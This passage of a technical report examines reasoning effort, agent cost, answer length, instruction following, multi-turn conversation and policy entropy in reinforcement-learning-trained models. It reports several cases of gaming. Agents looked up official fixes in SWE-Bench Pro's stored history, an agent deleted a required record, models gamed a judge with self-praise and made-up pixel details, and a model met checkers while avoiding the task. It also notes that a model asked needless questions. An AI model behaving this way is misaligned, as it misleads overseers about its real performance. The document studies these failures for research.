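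Agents magnify the expense because the model usually processes the whole history again at each step. If every step adds 1,000 tokens to the history, the model processes 55,000 tokens in total over ten steps and 210,000 over twenty. On the SWE-Bench Pro tasks that it always solved, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 14.7 steps at "low" effort and 28.4 at "xhigh", and its average input cost rose from $0.17 to $0.60.

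Turning reasoning off can cost more for the same reason. On tasks that GPT-5.6 Luna solved at every effort level, it averaged 21.5 steps with no reasoning and 5.4 at "low", and it cost 4.58 times as much without reasoning. *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect in Kimi K3. On two of the four tests, the model's replies and tool calls contained about twelve times as many tokens with reasoning off as at "low".

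### Tasks lost at higher effort

A model can fail tasks at a higher effort setting that it solved at a lower one, even when its average score rises. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 76 of the 89 Terminal-Bench tasks at "high" and 73 at "xhigh", where it failed eight tasks it had solved at "high" and solved five it had failed. All eight models failed at least one Terminal-Bench task at their highest setting that they had solved at their lowest. On GPQA, Inkling had a net gain of 16 questions from "low" to "medium", but at "medium" it failed all four attempts at five questions it had solved at "low".

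These reversals are weak evidence that more effort harms particular tasks, because each agentic task ran only once per level. If a model has an even chance of solving each of 20 tasks, whatever the effort, then from one run to the next it will on average lose five tasks it had solved and gain five it had failed. Losing eight and gaining five is therefore not remarkable.

Sun and colleagues checked this with DeepSWE, a set of 113 software tasks that its developers had run four times each at every effort level. They counted a task as lost only if all four runs at the higher level failed. Reversals still occurred, with Claude Sonnet 5 gaining seven tasks and losing twelve between "high" and "xhigh". But they found rates comparable to chance and do not claim a systematic decline. The cost result was more robust. On the tasks that each of five models solved at every level compared, the average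 cost rose with every increase in effort.

The extra steps also affected how often agents looked up answers. In the original version of SWE-Bench Pro, the software's stored history could contain the official repair. GPT-5.6 Sol read that repair on 15.9% of tasks at "low" and 75.0% at "xhigh", and its success rate rose from 61.4% to 77.3%. Once the researchers removed the history and restricted internet access, it scored 59.1% at both levels. Its apparent gain from effort therefore came largely from looking up answers, although the 44 tasks tested are too few to rule out a modest real gain. On the corrected version, Kimi K3 still improved by 16 points and DeepSeek V4 Flash by 18.

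Higher effort also led models to check their work more, both on tasks they passed at the lowest and highest settings and on tasks they failed at both. A check helps only if it tests the right thing. In one Terminal-Bench task, GLM-5.2 verified more at "max" but also rewrote the stored history and deleted a record that the task required it to preserve. The run at lower effort passed.

### Choosing before the task and choosing after it

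If no fixed level suits every task, a model might pick a level for each one. Sun and colleagues showed models the task description and asked them to choose the lowest level at which they could still solve the task. The results were not consistently better than assigning levels at random.

The models had to judge difficulty before trying anything, and they made the choice at low effort where that setting was available. A mathematics problem states everything the solver needs, but much of a software task's difficulty lies in files the agent has not yet opened. A bug that seems to need a one-line fix may involve five other components. The models also received no feedback on their choices, whereas AdaCtrl's training compares each tag with the model's actual success rate.

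Starting at low effort and escalating after a failure worked better. Sun and colleagues call this policy naïve laddering. The model first tries the task at its lowest reasoning level. If an external check rejects the result, it starts again at the highest level, and the user pays for both attempts. For GPT-5.6 Sol on Terminal-Bench, laddering raised success from 83.0% to 88.6% and cut cost by 17.4% compared with always using the highest level tested. For Kimi K3, success rose from 73.0% to 84.3% and cost fell by 30.5%.

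Laddering matched or beat the highest level for every model on every test. This was guaranteed because the researchers reconstructed the policy from existing runs and counted a success whenever either the lowest or the highest level succeeded. The amount of compute it uses is therefore more informative than its success rate.

If the two levels cost $c_{\text{low}}$ and $c_{\text{high}}$ per task, and low effort solves a share p of tasks, laddering is cheaper when

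$$c_{\text{low}} + (1-p)\,c_{\text{high}} < c_{\text{high}}, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{c_{\text{low}}}{c_{\text{high}}}$$

If low effort costs a quarter as much, it has to solve more than a quarter of the tasks for laddering to save money. This assumes failed tasks cost the same as others, although they may well cost more. Median savings were 25.3% on AIME, 41.5% on GPQA and 15.5% on the corrected SWE-Bench Pro. On Terminal-Bench, laddering cost more for four of the eight models. GLM-5.2, whose lowest reasoning level is already "high", cost 38.8% more.

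A second attempt helps at any effort level, so Sun and colleagues used the DeepSWE runs to compare laddering with two attempts at the same effort. The costs are averages per task.

| Model | Low, then low | Low, then xhigh | Xhigh, then xhigh |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.8%, $0.03 | 57.1%, $0.31 | 70.6%, $0.43 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.6%, $1.69 | 76.8%, $3.80 | 79.9%, $6.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.8%, $3.81 | 59.0%, $10.99 | 64.2%, $17.61 |

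Two tries at high effort solved the most tasks. Laddering scored within about three points of that for GPT-5.6 Sol at 63% of the cost, but more than 13 points lower for GPT-5.6 Luna, which rarely succeeded at "low" effort.

### Setting effort when no program can check the answer

Laddering needs a reliable way to check answers. The reconstruction used each test's own grader, but open-ended tasks have no such grader. A programmer with an incomplete test suite would sometimes accept a wrong repair and never escalate.

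A model judge is one possible substitute. *CLASHarness* (Lai, Zhong et al., 2026) tested agents on 600 office and computing tasks in which other agents supplied conflicting information. A model judge graded about 65% of the checks. Raising effort from "low" to "high" increased Claude Sonnet 5's pass rate from 13.8% to 20.8% and its cost by 46%. For the stronger Claude Opus 5, the pass rate rose only from 23.5% to 25.2%, which is within the margin of error, while the cost rose by 42%. The benefit of effort can therefore depend on the model even when the tasks are identical. But this judge used specific criteria that the researchers had derived from a completed solution, and a request for a short poem about a goldfish has no such solution.

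Reasoning can look useful in the trace without improving the result. Zeng and colleagues had a model judge mark text that an agent could drop without losing useful work. Kimi K3 wrote 6.6 times as many reasoning tokens at "max" as at "low", and the judge considered 66% of the reasoning at "max" useful. Success across the four tests rose from 69.7% at "low" to 78.4% at "high", but "max" brought no measurable improvement beyond that. Someone reading only the trace could easily have concluded that "max" was worthwhile, because much of the added reasoning was neither repetitive nor irrelevant.

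OpenAI and Anthropic both advise keeping effort fairly low for everyday writing and conversation, largely for speed and cost. OpenAI lists drafting and chat assistants among the uses for "low", and Anthropic suggests starting with "medium" or "low" for chat with Claude Sonnet 5.5. Anthropic's guidance for the older Claude Opus 4.7 also warns that "max" can lead to overthinking on some less demanding tasks. Neither company claims that lower effort makes writing more varied, and switching reasoning off does not restore variety.

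A reader can also act as the check by trying a low setting and raising it if the reply isn't good enough. This manual laddering works best when more reasoning could fix the fault, such as when advice ignores a stated constraint. But the reader can't tell whether a satisfactory reply would have been better at a higher setting. Sun and colleagues compare effort to what economists call a credence good, a service such as a car repair whose necessity the buyer can't judge even afterwards.

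A developer with many users can measure the difference directly by generating replies to the same prompts at two settings and asking readers to choose between them in a blind comparison. The comparison has to be repeated for new models. For example, Anthropic advises against carrying an old setting over to Claude Sonnet 5.5, because its levels do not produce the same amount of thinking as those of Claude Sonnet 5.

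## Answer length and conversation

Verbosity means using more words in the final answer than the user's request needs. Overthinking happens in the reasoning trace, and a model can do either without the other. It can reason for thousands of tokens and then answer "77", or skip reasoning and write five paragraphs when asked for the capital of France. Changing how much a model reasons may barely change the length of its replies, as with Fable 5.2's effort setting.

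### Where wordy answers come from

A checking program gives a padded answer and a plain one the same reward, as long as it can find the right result in both. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a large open-weight model, includes a formula for what happens to a habit in such a case. Let π be the share of sampled outputs that show the habit. Let g be the extra reward those outputs receive, measured in standard deviations within a GRPO group. The log-odds of the habit, $L = \log(\pi/(1-\pi))$, then change at the rate

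$$\frac{dL}{dt} \approx 2c\,g\,\pi(1-\pi)$$

where c is a constant of the training recipe. A habit with a positive g spreads, one with a negative g dies out, and one with a g of zero stays as common as it was. Rare habits change slowly. If half of all outputs contain padding, π(1 − π) is 0.25, but if 2% do, it is about 0.02.

Reflection fitted the constant on a single run. A corresponding formula for the reward then predicted the gains in 318 runs with a correlation of 0.79, and the formula for habits correctly predicted whether particular faults would become more or less common. By this reasoning, RLVR should leave padding about as common as fine-tuning made it, unless padded answers are correct more often.

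A learned reward is more likely to favour padding. Reflection found that its reward model scored longer responses higher, so it subtracted a penalty proportional to the length of the final answer. Human raters are also reputed to prefer longer answers, but the company's ratings suggest that their preferences depend on which answers they are comparing. Raters scored answers on nine attributes, including coverage (whether the answer deals with every part of the request) and focus (whether it avoids tangents, filler and repetition). Coverage was the strongest influence on overall preference when the answers came from early, weaker versions of the model, and focus gained influence as the model improved. Some of the apparent preference for length may therefore be a preference for complete answers, although these ratings don't separate the effect of length from that of content.

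Model judges can also reward padding that no reader would want. *Vero* (Sarch, Cai et al., 2026) trained models to answer questions about images and used another language model to score the open-ended answers. In early runs, the models began to praise their own answers with phrases such as "this response fully satisfies the prompt". When describing screenshots, they gave distances in pixels and exact colour codes that nobody could reliably read from the image. The researchers told the judge to give the lowest score to any answer that evaluated itself, and they report that stricter instructions of this kind were enough to stop the models from gaming the judge.

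The evidence that RLVR lengthens answers is weaker. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) found that two reasoning models, o3 and R1, gave replies that were on average 33% longer than those of conventional models. But R1's other training stages could also have lengthened its answers.

### A model that answered too briefly

*Vero* also contains the clearest case of the opposite effect, in which reinforcement learning made answers too short. Sarch and colleagues started with Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, a small assistant that accepts images. Their full training set has 600,000 examples, split equally among six categories. Five cover charts and documents, science and mathematics, spatial tasks, general knowledge, and finding or counting objects. The sixth covers instruction following, captions and other open-ended requests.

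They first left out the sixth category and trained on the other 500,000 examples. The model put its answer between tags so that a program could check it. One question in the data asks what kind of bird a picture shows, and the reference answer is "Seagull". If the checker requires an exact match, only that word earns the reward, so a helpful sentence about a seagull on a pier earns nothing. After this training, the model gave terse answers to every kind of request. The scores below are averages over three tests of open-ended replies and instruction following.

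| Training of Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct | Score |
|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 64.8 |
| Five categories, answers in tags | 26.8 |
| The same, with guidelines in the system prompt and a boxed format for short answers | 47.7 |
| All six categories, each with a suitable reward | 70.6 |
| All six categories, with one mathematics checker for everything | 34.3 |

The guidelines and the new format recovered just over half of the loss. Adding the sixth category, with rewards designed for it, raised the score above where it started and kept the gains in the other categories.

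The last two rows separate the effect of the prompts from that of the reward. Both runs used the same 600,000 examples, but replacing the suitable rewards with a mathematics checker lowered the score by 36 points. Open-ended prompts helped little when the checker could not identify good answers to them.

The repair used both a judge and verifiable rewards. The judge scored open-ended answers from 1 to 10. For prompts with explicit constraints, such as a word limit or a required keyword, a program calculated the share of constraints that the answer met. The judge used in training, Qwen3-32B, also graded some of the tests, and a related model graded others, so part of the rise from 64.8 to 70.6 may come from the model learning to write answers that this judge scores highly. That can't explain the fall to 26.8, because that run did not use the judge in training.

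Models also reasoned at length before giving short answers. In related runs on a newer Qwen model, training on science and mathematics questions, whose answers are typically a number or a symbol, produced reasoning traces averaging 1,576 words. Training on general knowledge questions produced traces averaging only 76 words.

Other experiments suggest that the damage comes from narrow training in general. For Qwen2.5, training on any one of the five checkable categories lowered the score for captions and instructions by 16 to 36 points. Training only on captions and instructions lowered every other category by 2 to 8 points. Training on a mixture of all six categories, with the same total number of examples, improved the scores for all of them. Ordinary fine-tuning on a different dataset, without any reinforcement learning, also lowered the score for captions and instructions, from 64.8 to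 52.2.

### Following instructions

An answer of the right length can still fail to meet the user's other requirements. *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) introduced MathIF, a test of 420 mathematics problems with added constraints, such as using no commas or ending with an exact phrase. A program checks the output, and the best of 23 reasoning models met all the constraints on 50.7% of the problems.

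To find out whether training was responsible, Fu and colleagues trained several Qwen2.5 models in different ways. These are the results for the general 7-billion-parameter model:

| Training | All constraints met, % | Average mathematics accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 16.0 | 13.6 |
| Distillation from a reasoning model | 7.9 | 23.1 |
| Distillation, then RLVR | 7.6 | 32.8 |
| RLVR alone | 10.5 | 28.4 |
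| RLVR alone, with a small reward for format | 14.5 | 24.8 |

Distillation impaired instruction following more than RLVR did. RLVR alone reduced the number of fully compliant outputs from 67 to 44. Adding a format reward of 0.1 for using the reasoning tags raised it to 61 but somewhat reduced performance in mathematics. These counts are small, and even the base model followed few of the instructions. The smaller general model scored slightly higher after RLVR with the format reward than its base model did. Two models specialised in mathematics stayed within about two points of their starting scores.

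One likely cause is the amount of text between the instruction and the answer. Compliance fell as traces got longer, but this could mean that hard problems lead to both long traces and mistakes. So Fu and colleagues made a small distilled model keep reasoning on the same grade-school problems by adding "Wait" whenever it was about to stop. The share of constraints it met fell steadily as they raised the number of additions from two to eight. In another experiment, they repeated the constraint at the end of the trace. Qwen3-32B then met all constraints on 59.3% of problems instead of 43.8%, so it had evidently been able to follow more instructions than it did. However, its mathematics accuracy fell from 70.0% to 63.8%.

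*When Thinking Fails* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports similar losses, but mostly from prompting models to reason step by step. On IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with simple checkable constraints, 13 of 14 models did worse when asked to reason first. Llama-3-8B fell from 75.2% to 59.0%. These results are weak evidence about RLVR because only the prompt changed. Two comparisons with models trained to reason show much smaller losses. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 90.6% without thinking and 90.2% with it, while DeepSeek V3 scored 85.2% and R1 scored 83.3%.

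Li and colleagues also read the outputs to see what had changed. Reasoning helped with strict formats and unusual requirements, such as using the letter q six times. It hurt when the model planned the content but missed a simple limit. It also hurt when the model added an explanation intended to be helpful that broke a rule, so verbosity made the answer wrong.

Verifiable rewards can also teach a model to follow instructions. Reflection trained Beam on requests with constraints that a Python program could check. When only the program graded answers, Beam learned to satisfy the constraints while avoiding the task, so Reflection also required a judge to confirm that the answer addressed the request. Together with a second set of tasks, in which a judge checked many constraints at once, this training raised Beam's score by 24.7% on IFBench, an instruction-following test that it had not trained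 on.

### Requests that emerge over several turns

In conversation, people often leave out details and add them later. Laban and colleagues simulated this by splitting complete requests into pieces. In one request, Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the user asks how long he will take to have 60. Eight melt each hour, so he gains 12 an hour and needs five hours. In the split version, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready, then gives the other facts one at a time. A model that responds before the user mentions the melting will probably answer three hours.

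The study covered 600 requests, 15 models and six kinds of task, including code, database queries and summaries. Scores fell by an average of 39% when the details arrived over several turns. When the same details arrived together as a list in one message, models kept 95% of their original performance, so the rewording was not the main problem. Scores in good runs fell by 16%, but models became much less consistent, and the gap between good and bad runs on the same request more than doubled. Models tended to guess at missing details, propose a full solution too early and then stick to it.

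Reasoning training neither prevented this drop nor clearly made it worse. R1 kept 61% of its single-message performance and o3 kept 64%, compared with 58% for GPT-4o and 62% for GPT-4.1. Claude 3 Haiku, which came out before the first reasoning models, kept only 52%, so RLVR can't be the original cause. Laban and colleagues suggest that longer replies contain more assumptions, which a model later confuses with facts from the user. If so, verbosity should hurt performance in conversation, but o3 and R1 gave longer replies without a larger drop.

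A reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else could still encourage early guessing, because asking the user a question scores 0, while a guess sometimes scores 1. *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL with Verifiable Accuracy* (2025) adds a verifiable reward for abstaining, which reduced the loss of performance in multi-turn conversations.

Tests on newer models show modest progress. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban's team repeated the experiment in early 2026 on models from GPT-5 onward. The average drop fell from 39% to 33%, and some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks. *Found in Conversation* (2026) reproduced a drop of at least 31% in smaller models, then recovered 75% to 100% of it by training them on their own outputs. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026),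 which added document search, at least one model kept nearly all of its single-message performance.

Laban and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to models becoming less reliable. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) argues instead that models can solve the task but misread what the user intends.

Reasoning can help in long conversations. *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026) compared five model families with thinking switched on and off, and thinking raised scores in all five by 7.1 to 14.0 points. The gains were smallest on tests of whether a model avoids acting too early, the fault that Laban and colleagues had observed.

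### Long reasoning with a learned reward

*Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (Bhaskar, Ye and Chen, 2025) tested whether reasoning itself makes models worse at conversation by adding it to ordinary chat training. The paper compared pairs of models that differed only in whether they were trained to write a reasoning trace. Both models in each pair learned from example responses written by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, then trained with GRPO on about 7,500 real user requests. The reward came from a model of human preferences that scored only the final answer. The chat scores below are averages over three benchmarks judged by models, and each cell gives the result without reasoning, then with it.

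| Starting model | Chat | IFBench |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 32.1 → 35.4 | 17.7 → 15.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 31.0 → 34.7 | 19.7 → 21.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, assistant | 35.8 → 44.0 | 21.1 → 22.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, assistant | 31.8 → 39.2 | 17.0 → 20.1 |

Reasoning raised chat scores by 3 to 8 points in all four pairs and improved instruction following in three. The paper gives the overall chat gain as 3 to 7 points. Some of this gain could come from length, since a learned reward and a model judge may both score long replies higher. The evaluation controls for length, which should reduce that risk but may not remove it.

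Bhaskar and colleagues also compared their models with similar ones trained to reason about mathematics, which scored 10 to 25 points lower on chat and creative writing. That comparison is much less controlled, because the mathematics models had different training data and several had learned by distillation.

The reward and the choice of prompts therefore explain the poor chat results better than the reasoning does. When Bhaskar and colleagues added reasoning and kept the reward fixed, chat improved. Sarch and colleagues used reasoning and the same prompts in both runs, and changing the reward moved scores on open-ended tasks and instruction following by 36 points. No study has tested every combination of reward, prompts and reasoning on one model, but these two comparisons support the same conclusion.

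More reasoning can also do harm. Forced extra reasoning reduced compliance on MathIF, and Reflection found that higher effort made its model answer factual questions that it should have declined. Before reinforcement learning, 41% of the test questions that the model declined at low effort became wrong answers at high effort. Reflection then trained the model with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0.5 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer, so that answering raised the expected reward only if the model had a better than even chance of being right. After this training, the share fell to 12%.

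Instruction following can also decline when training uses neither reasoning nor a checking program. In the study by Bhaskar and colleagues, the assistant version of Qwen2.5-7B scored 28.2 on IFBench before any further training. Fine-tuning without traces lowered this to 19.0, and training with the learned reward lowered it to 17.0.

### A separate teacher for conversation

Reflection addressed these problems in Beam, released in November 2026, by training two specialists from the same checkpoint. The agentic teacher learned coding, mathematics, science and computer tasks, largely through reinforcement learning. The alignment teacher learned conversation, instruction following, factual accuracy and safety, with rewards from programs, judges with lists of criteria, and a reward model calibrated to human ratings.

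For open-ended conversation, the reward model compared each answer with a fixed response from another model and rated it on a five-level scale from strongly worse to strongly better. In the first version of this training, the model improved initially, then collapsed as it learned to exploit the reward. To find such failures, Reflection collected new human ratings every two weeks on answers from the latest version of the model. Five people rated each pair of answers, and the company averaged the three ratings that agreed most.

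In another part of the training, some tasks required the model to ask a simulated user for missing information. As a result, it began asking needless questions in ordinary conversation too. Reflection added one penalty for unnecessary content, such as these questions, and another for withholding an answer the model could have given. Using both discouraged the model from solving one problem by creating the other.

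The company then combined the specialists by using them as teachers for a single student model. The student wrote its own outputs and learned, at each token, to match one teacher's probabilities for the next token. The alignment teacher supervised all the conversation, and the agentic teacher supervised all the mathematics and code. For instruction following, each supervised about half of the outputs. Human raters preferred Beam's conversational answers to those of GLM-5.2, another open-weight model, 56.3% of the time.

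Reflection published no conversation score for the agentic teacher, so it is unclear how much chat quality Beam would have lost without the second specialist. The company put hard reasoning problems inside casual conversation to check whether the student behaved like a different model depending on the type of prompt. The student's reasoning held up, but models sometimes ignored small changes to these prompts, such as a request for a different output format, and needed stronger cues before they behaved as the alignment teacher would.

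## Policy entropy and why it falls

Long reasoning and wordy answers are visible in a single output. Critics of RLVR also claim that training lowers a model's token entropy, which would make several outputs to the same prompt more alike. Reinforcement learning researchers call the model being trained the "policy" and often call its average token entropy "policy entropy".

### Token entropy and whole-output entropy

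At one position in a text, the entropy depends on the probability p(v) of each possible next token v:

$$H = -\sum_v p(v)\log p(v)$$

Entropy computed with natural logarithms is measured in nats. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.80 nats. Since $e^{0.80}$ is about 2.2, the model is roughly as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.2 equally likely tokens. A model that is certain of the next token has zero entropy. Researchers usually average entropy over every position in a batch of sampled outputs.

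The entropy of whole outputs uses the same formula but treats each complete output as one option. It equals the expected sum of the token entropies along the output, so it also depends on length. Suppose training takes a model from 100-token outputs averaging 0.5 nats per token to 1,000-token outputs averaging 0.1. Average token entropy falls by 80%, but whole-output entropy doubles, from 50 nats to 100.

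Neither figure measures how many methods a model uses. In the earlier example, a model picks one of three methods at a single word, after which the next 300 tokens are fully determined. If the methods are equally likely, its whole-output entropy is 1.1 nats and its average token entropy is below 0.004. A second model always uses the same method, but its wording has an entropy of 0.1 nats per token, or 30 nats over 300 tokens. The second model has more entropy by both measures even though it uses only one method.

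### Which updates lower entropy

A model gives each token a score, called a logit. The token's probability is proportional to e raised to that score, and training changes the scores. The table shows the effect of raising or lowering one logit by 0.5 in the three-token example.

| Change to one logit | That token's probability | New probability / old | Entropy, nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 0.80 |
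| First token, +0.5 | 0.70 → 0.79 | 1.13 | 0.64 |
| Third token, +0.5 | 0.10 → 0.15 | 1.55 | 0.88 |
| First token, −0.5 | 0.70 → 0.59 | 0.84 | 0.94 |
| Third token, −0.5 | 0.10 → 0.06 | 0.63 | 0.73 |

Making a likely token more likely lowers entropy, and so does making a rare token rarer. The opposite changes raise it. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, express this as a covariance rule. If Δz(v) is the change in token v's logit, then for small changes

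$$\Delta H \approx -\,\text{Cov}\big(\log p(v),\, \Delta z(v)\big)$$

The covariance is positive when the tokens that were already likely gain the most. For the first update in the table, it is 0.156, so the rule predicts that entropy falls from 0.80 to about 0.65 nats, close to the true value of 0.64. When only one logit rises, entropy falls if that token's probability was above $e^{-H}$, which is 0.45 here, so reinforcing the second token, whose probability is 0.2, would also raise entropy.

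The simplest training algorithm changes each logit in proportion to the token's probability times its advantage. Entropy then falls when likely tokens tend to have high advantages. This should be common in a capable model, because its likely tokens lead to correct answers more often than its unlikely ones. When Cui and colleagues trained a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters, the covariance between likelihood and advantage was large early on, when entropy fell fastest, and stayed positive throughout. It was higher on easy problems than on hard ones. A few tokens contributed most of it. At the first step, the top 0.02% of tokens had an average covariance of 5.65, compared with 0.003 for all tokens.

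The rule assumes that each logit can change independently, but a real model computes all its logits from shared weights. Tests of the rule have had mixed results. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (Yu, Li and Wu, 2026) compared successive saved versions of its models and found that the rule predicted the direction of the entropy change in 42 of 44 cases. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (Jin, Gao and colleagues, 2025) found only a weak relationship, perhaps because the theory assumes a simpler optimiser than the one used in its experiments.

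Jin and colleagues also tested the effects of positive and negative advantages separately, using a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model specialised in mathematics. Ordinary GRPO reduced the model's entropy from about 0.37 nats to 0.018. Training without negative-advantage tokens reduced it to 0.015, while training without positive-advantage tokens raised it to 0.88. They argue that most sampled tokens were already likely, so reinforcing them concentrates the probabilities further and discouraging them spreads the probabilities out.

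### An entropy budget for accuracy

Cui and colleagues trained 11 base models from four families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics and code. They did not use a KL penalty or any other measure to preserve entropy. In every run, entropy dropped sharply at the start and kept falling towards zero, while accuracy rose quickly and then levelled off. On average, the first 200 of 2,400 training steps accounted for 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy.

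They fitted the relationship between accuracy R and entropy H with a curve that has two constants for each model and dataset:

$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

"The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models" relates accuracy R to policy entropy H by the fitted formula R = −a·exp(H) + b. Accuracy reaches b − a when entropy reaches zero, and the paper treats this value as a ceiling. Suppose a is 0.2 and b is 0.6 (invented values). Accuracy is then about 15% at 0.8 nats, 30% at 0.4 nats and 40% at zero. On this view, the model gains reward by becoming less uncertain and stops improving once it has no uncertainty left.

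When fitted to only the first 36 steps, the curve predicted the final accuracy of the Qwen2.5 models with an average error of 0.5 percentage points in mathematics and 1.9 in code. Three training algorithms produced the same curve. *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models* (2025) derives an approximate version of the formula from theory, but only under restrictive assumptions, including a particular learning rate schedule.

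A good fit does not establish that falling entropy causes the gains in accuracy. Entropy and accuracy both change quickly at first and then level off, so a smooth curve could connect them even if something else drove both. Jin and colleagues tested this by adding a term to the training objective that kept entropy from falling far. The model kept much of its entropy, finishing at 0.31 nats compared with 0.018 under ordinary GRPO. Its average accuracy on five mathematics tests was 45.4%, compared with 45.0% under ordinary GRPO.

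This result weakens the idea that accuracy can rise only if entropy falls, but it does not contradict the fitted curve, which describes only training without such measures. Cui and colleagues also say that the curve may not be universal, and they attribute the ceiling to the loss of entropy, not to an inherent limit of reinforcement learning. High entropy is not always better for accuracy, however. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) cites work in which performance improved when researchers deliberately minimised entropy.

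The relationship also varies by subject. As Jin and colleagues trained models on mathematics alone, the rank correlation between entropy and accuracy was −0.89 on a coding test, so accuracy was higher when entropy was lower. On IFEval, which tests simple instructions, it was +0.63, so models with lower entropy tended to follow instructions less well. On four of the five mathematics tests, it was between −0.15 and +0.09. Jin and colleagues also measured the model's uncertainty about the tokens in the prompts. This fell most for mathematics prompts but also fell for others, which suggests that training on mathematics changes how the model handles other subjects too.

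### How clipping contributes

With GRPO's usual clipping limit of 20%, training stops reinforcing a token when the ratio of its new to old probability exceeds 1.2, and stops discouraging it when the ratio falls below 0.8. In the table of logit changes, both updates to the first token stay within these limits, at 1.13 and 0.84, while both updates to the third exceed them, at 1.55 and 0.63. The same change in logit can therefore stay within the limits for a likely token but exceed them for a rare one. A token with a probability of 0.9 cannot reach the upper limit, because its probability would have to exceed 1.

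The upper clipping limit lowers entropy because it restricts the reinforcement of rare tokens, which would otherwise raise it. Discouraging rare tokens reduces entropy, so the lower limit, which restricts this, has the opposite effect. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) proves this for a simplified model of training in which rewards are random. Random rewards give no information about which tokens are better, so to a first approximation, the expected change in entropy would be zero without clipping, and any expected change with clipping comes from the two limits.

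The proof also relies on the fact that language models usually give most of the probability to a few tokens and spread the rest over a long tail of rare ones. The result need not hold for other distributions. In experiments on several model families, Park and colleagues found that training with the usual clipping lowered entropy even when the rewards were random and so carried no information about which answers were correct.

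Jin and colleagues tried several limits on their mathematics model, with four updates per batch:

| Upper limit | Lower limit | Entropy after training, nats |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 0.018 |
| 28% | 20% | 0.54 |
| 20% | 28% | 0.016 |
| 20% | 12% | 0.047 |
| none | none | 0.067 |

Loosening the upper clipping limit raised entropy and tightening the lower one raised it slightly, both as the theory predicts. Many developers loosen the upper limit as a remedy for this reason. But removing both limits still left entropy far below its starting value of 0.37, so clipping wasn't the only cause of the fall.

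Xu, Zhao and colleagues provide stronger evidence of this in *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026). They updated the model only once per batch, so the probabilities had not changed before the update and clipping never took effect. Entropy still fell from about 0.25 nats to nearly zero, mostly within the first 50 steps, much as it did with eight updates per batch. By their estimates, the token updates that lowered entropy consistently outweighed those that raised it.

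Other training choices affect how fast and how far entropy falls. In the runs by Jin and colleagues, entropy finished at 0.118 nats with one update per batch, 0.023 with two and 0.018 with four. It also tended to fall further when the training problems were less varied.

### What a KL penalty asks for

These results concern the path of training. One can also ask what a perfectly trained model would look like, which depends on the objective. With a KL penalty of strength β, training tries to maximise the average reward minus β times the model's divergence from the reference model. (This β is unrelated to the price per token in a length penalty.) The best possible policy is

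$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ is the reference model's probability of output y, R(y) is its reward, and Z rescales the results so they sum to one. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, use this known formula to compare any two outputs:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}\; e^{(R(y_1)-R(y_2))/\beta}$$

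If both outputs earn the same reward, the exponential is 1 and the outputs keep their old ratio, whatever the value of β. Suppose the reference model answers the earlier question about the sum of the primes below 20 by adding them in order 30% of the time and by pairing them off 2% of the time, and is wrong otherwise. Correct answers earn 1, wrong ones earn 0, and β is 0.1. The best policy adds in order about 94% of the time and pairs off about 6% of the time. Pairing has become three times as common, but adding in order is still 15 times as common as pairing.

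GX-Chen and colleagues call such a result a collapse because they expect a diverse policy to give every high-reward output a high probability. But training leaves the correct answers exactly as varied relative to one another as before, so by another standard nothing has collapsed. The title's claim is therefore strongest where rewards differ.

Even a small difference in reward can then eliminate an answer. If two outputs were equally likely at first and their rewards differ by 0.1, a β of 0.001, which is a common setting, makes the one with the higher reward more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. A length penalty can easily create a small difference in practice. At 0.0002 per token, a correct answer that is 100 tokens longer than another correct answer loses 0.02 in reward, which makes it almost 500 million times less likely at the same β.

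*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives the same formula but concludes that a KL penalty prevents collapse, because every output the reference model could produce keeps some probability. This is mathematically true, but an output with a probability of 10⁻⁴³ will never appear in practice.

The formula describes the best policy, but a training run may stop long before reaching it. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that GRPO's usual estimate of the penalty may correspond to a different form of KL divergence, which has a different best policy. That policy also preserves the old ratio between equally rewarded outputs.

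### When nothing in the objective decides

Many recipes for reasoning models leave out the KL penalty, so the objective is just the average reward. That average is the same whether a model splits its correct answers between two methods or always uses one, so which methods the model keeps depends on the details of training.

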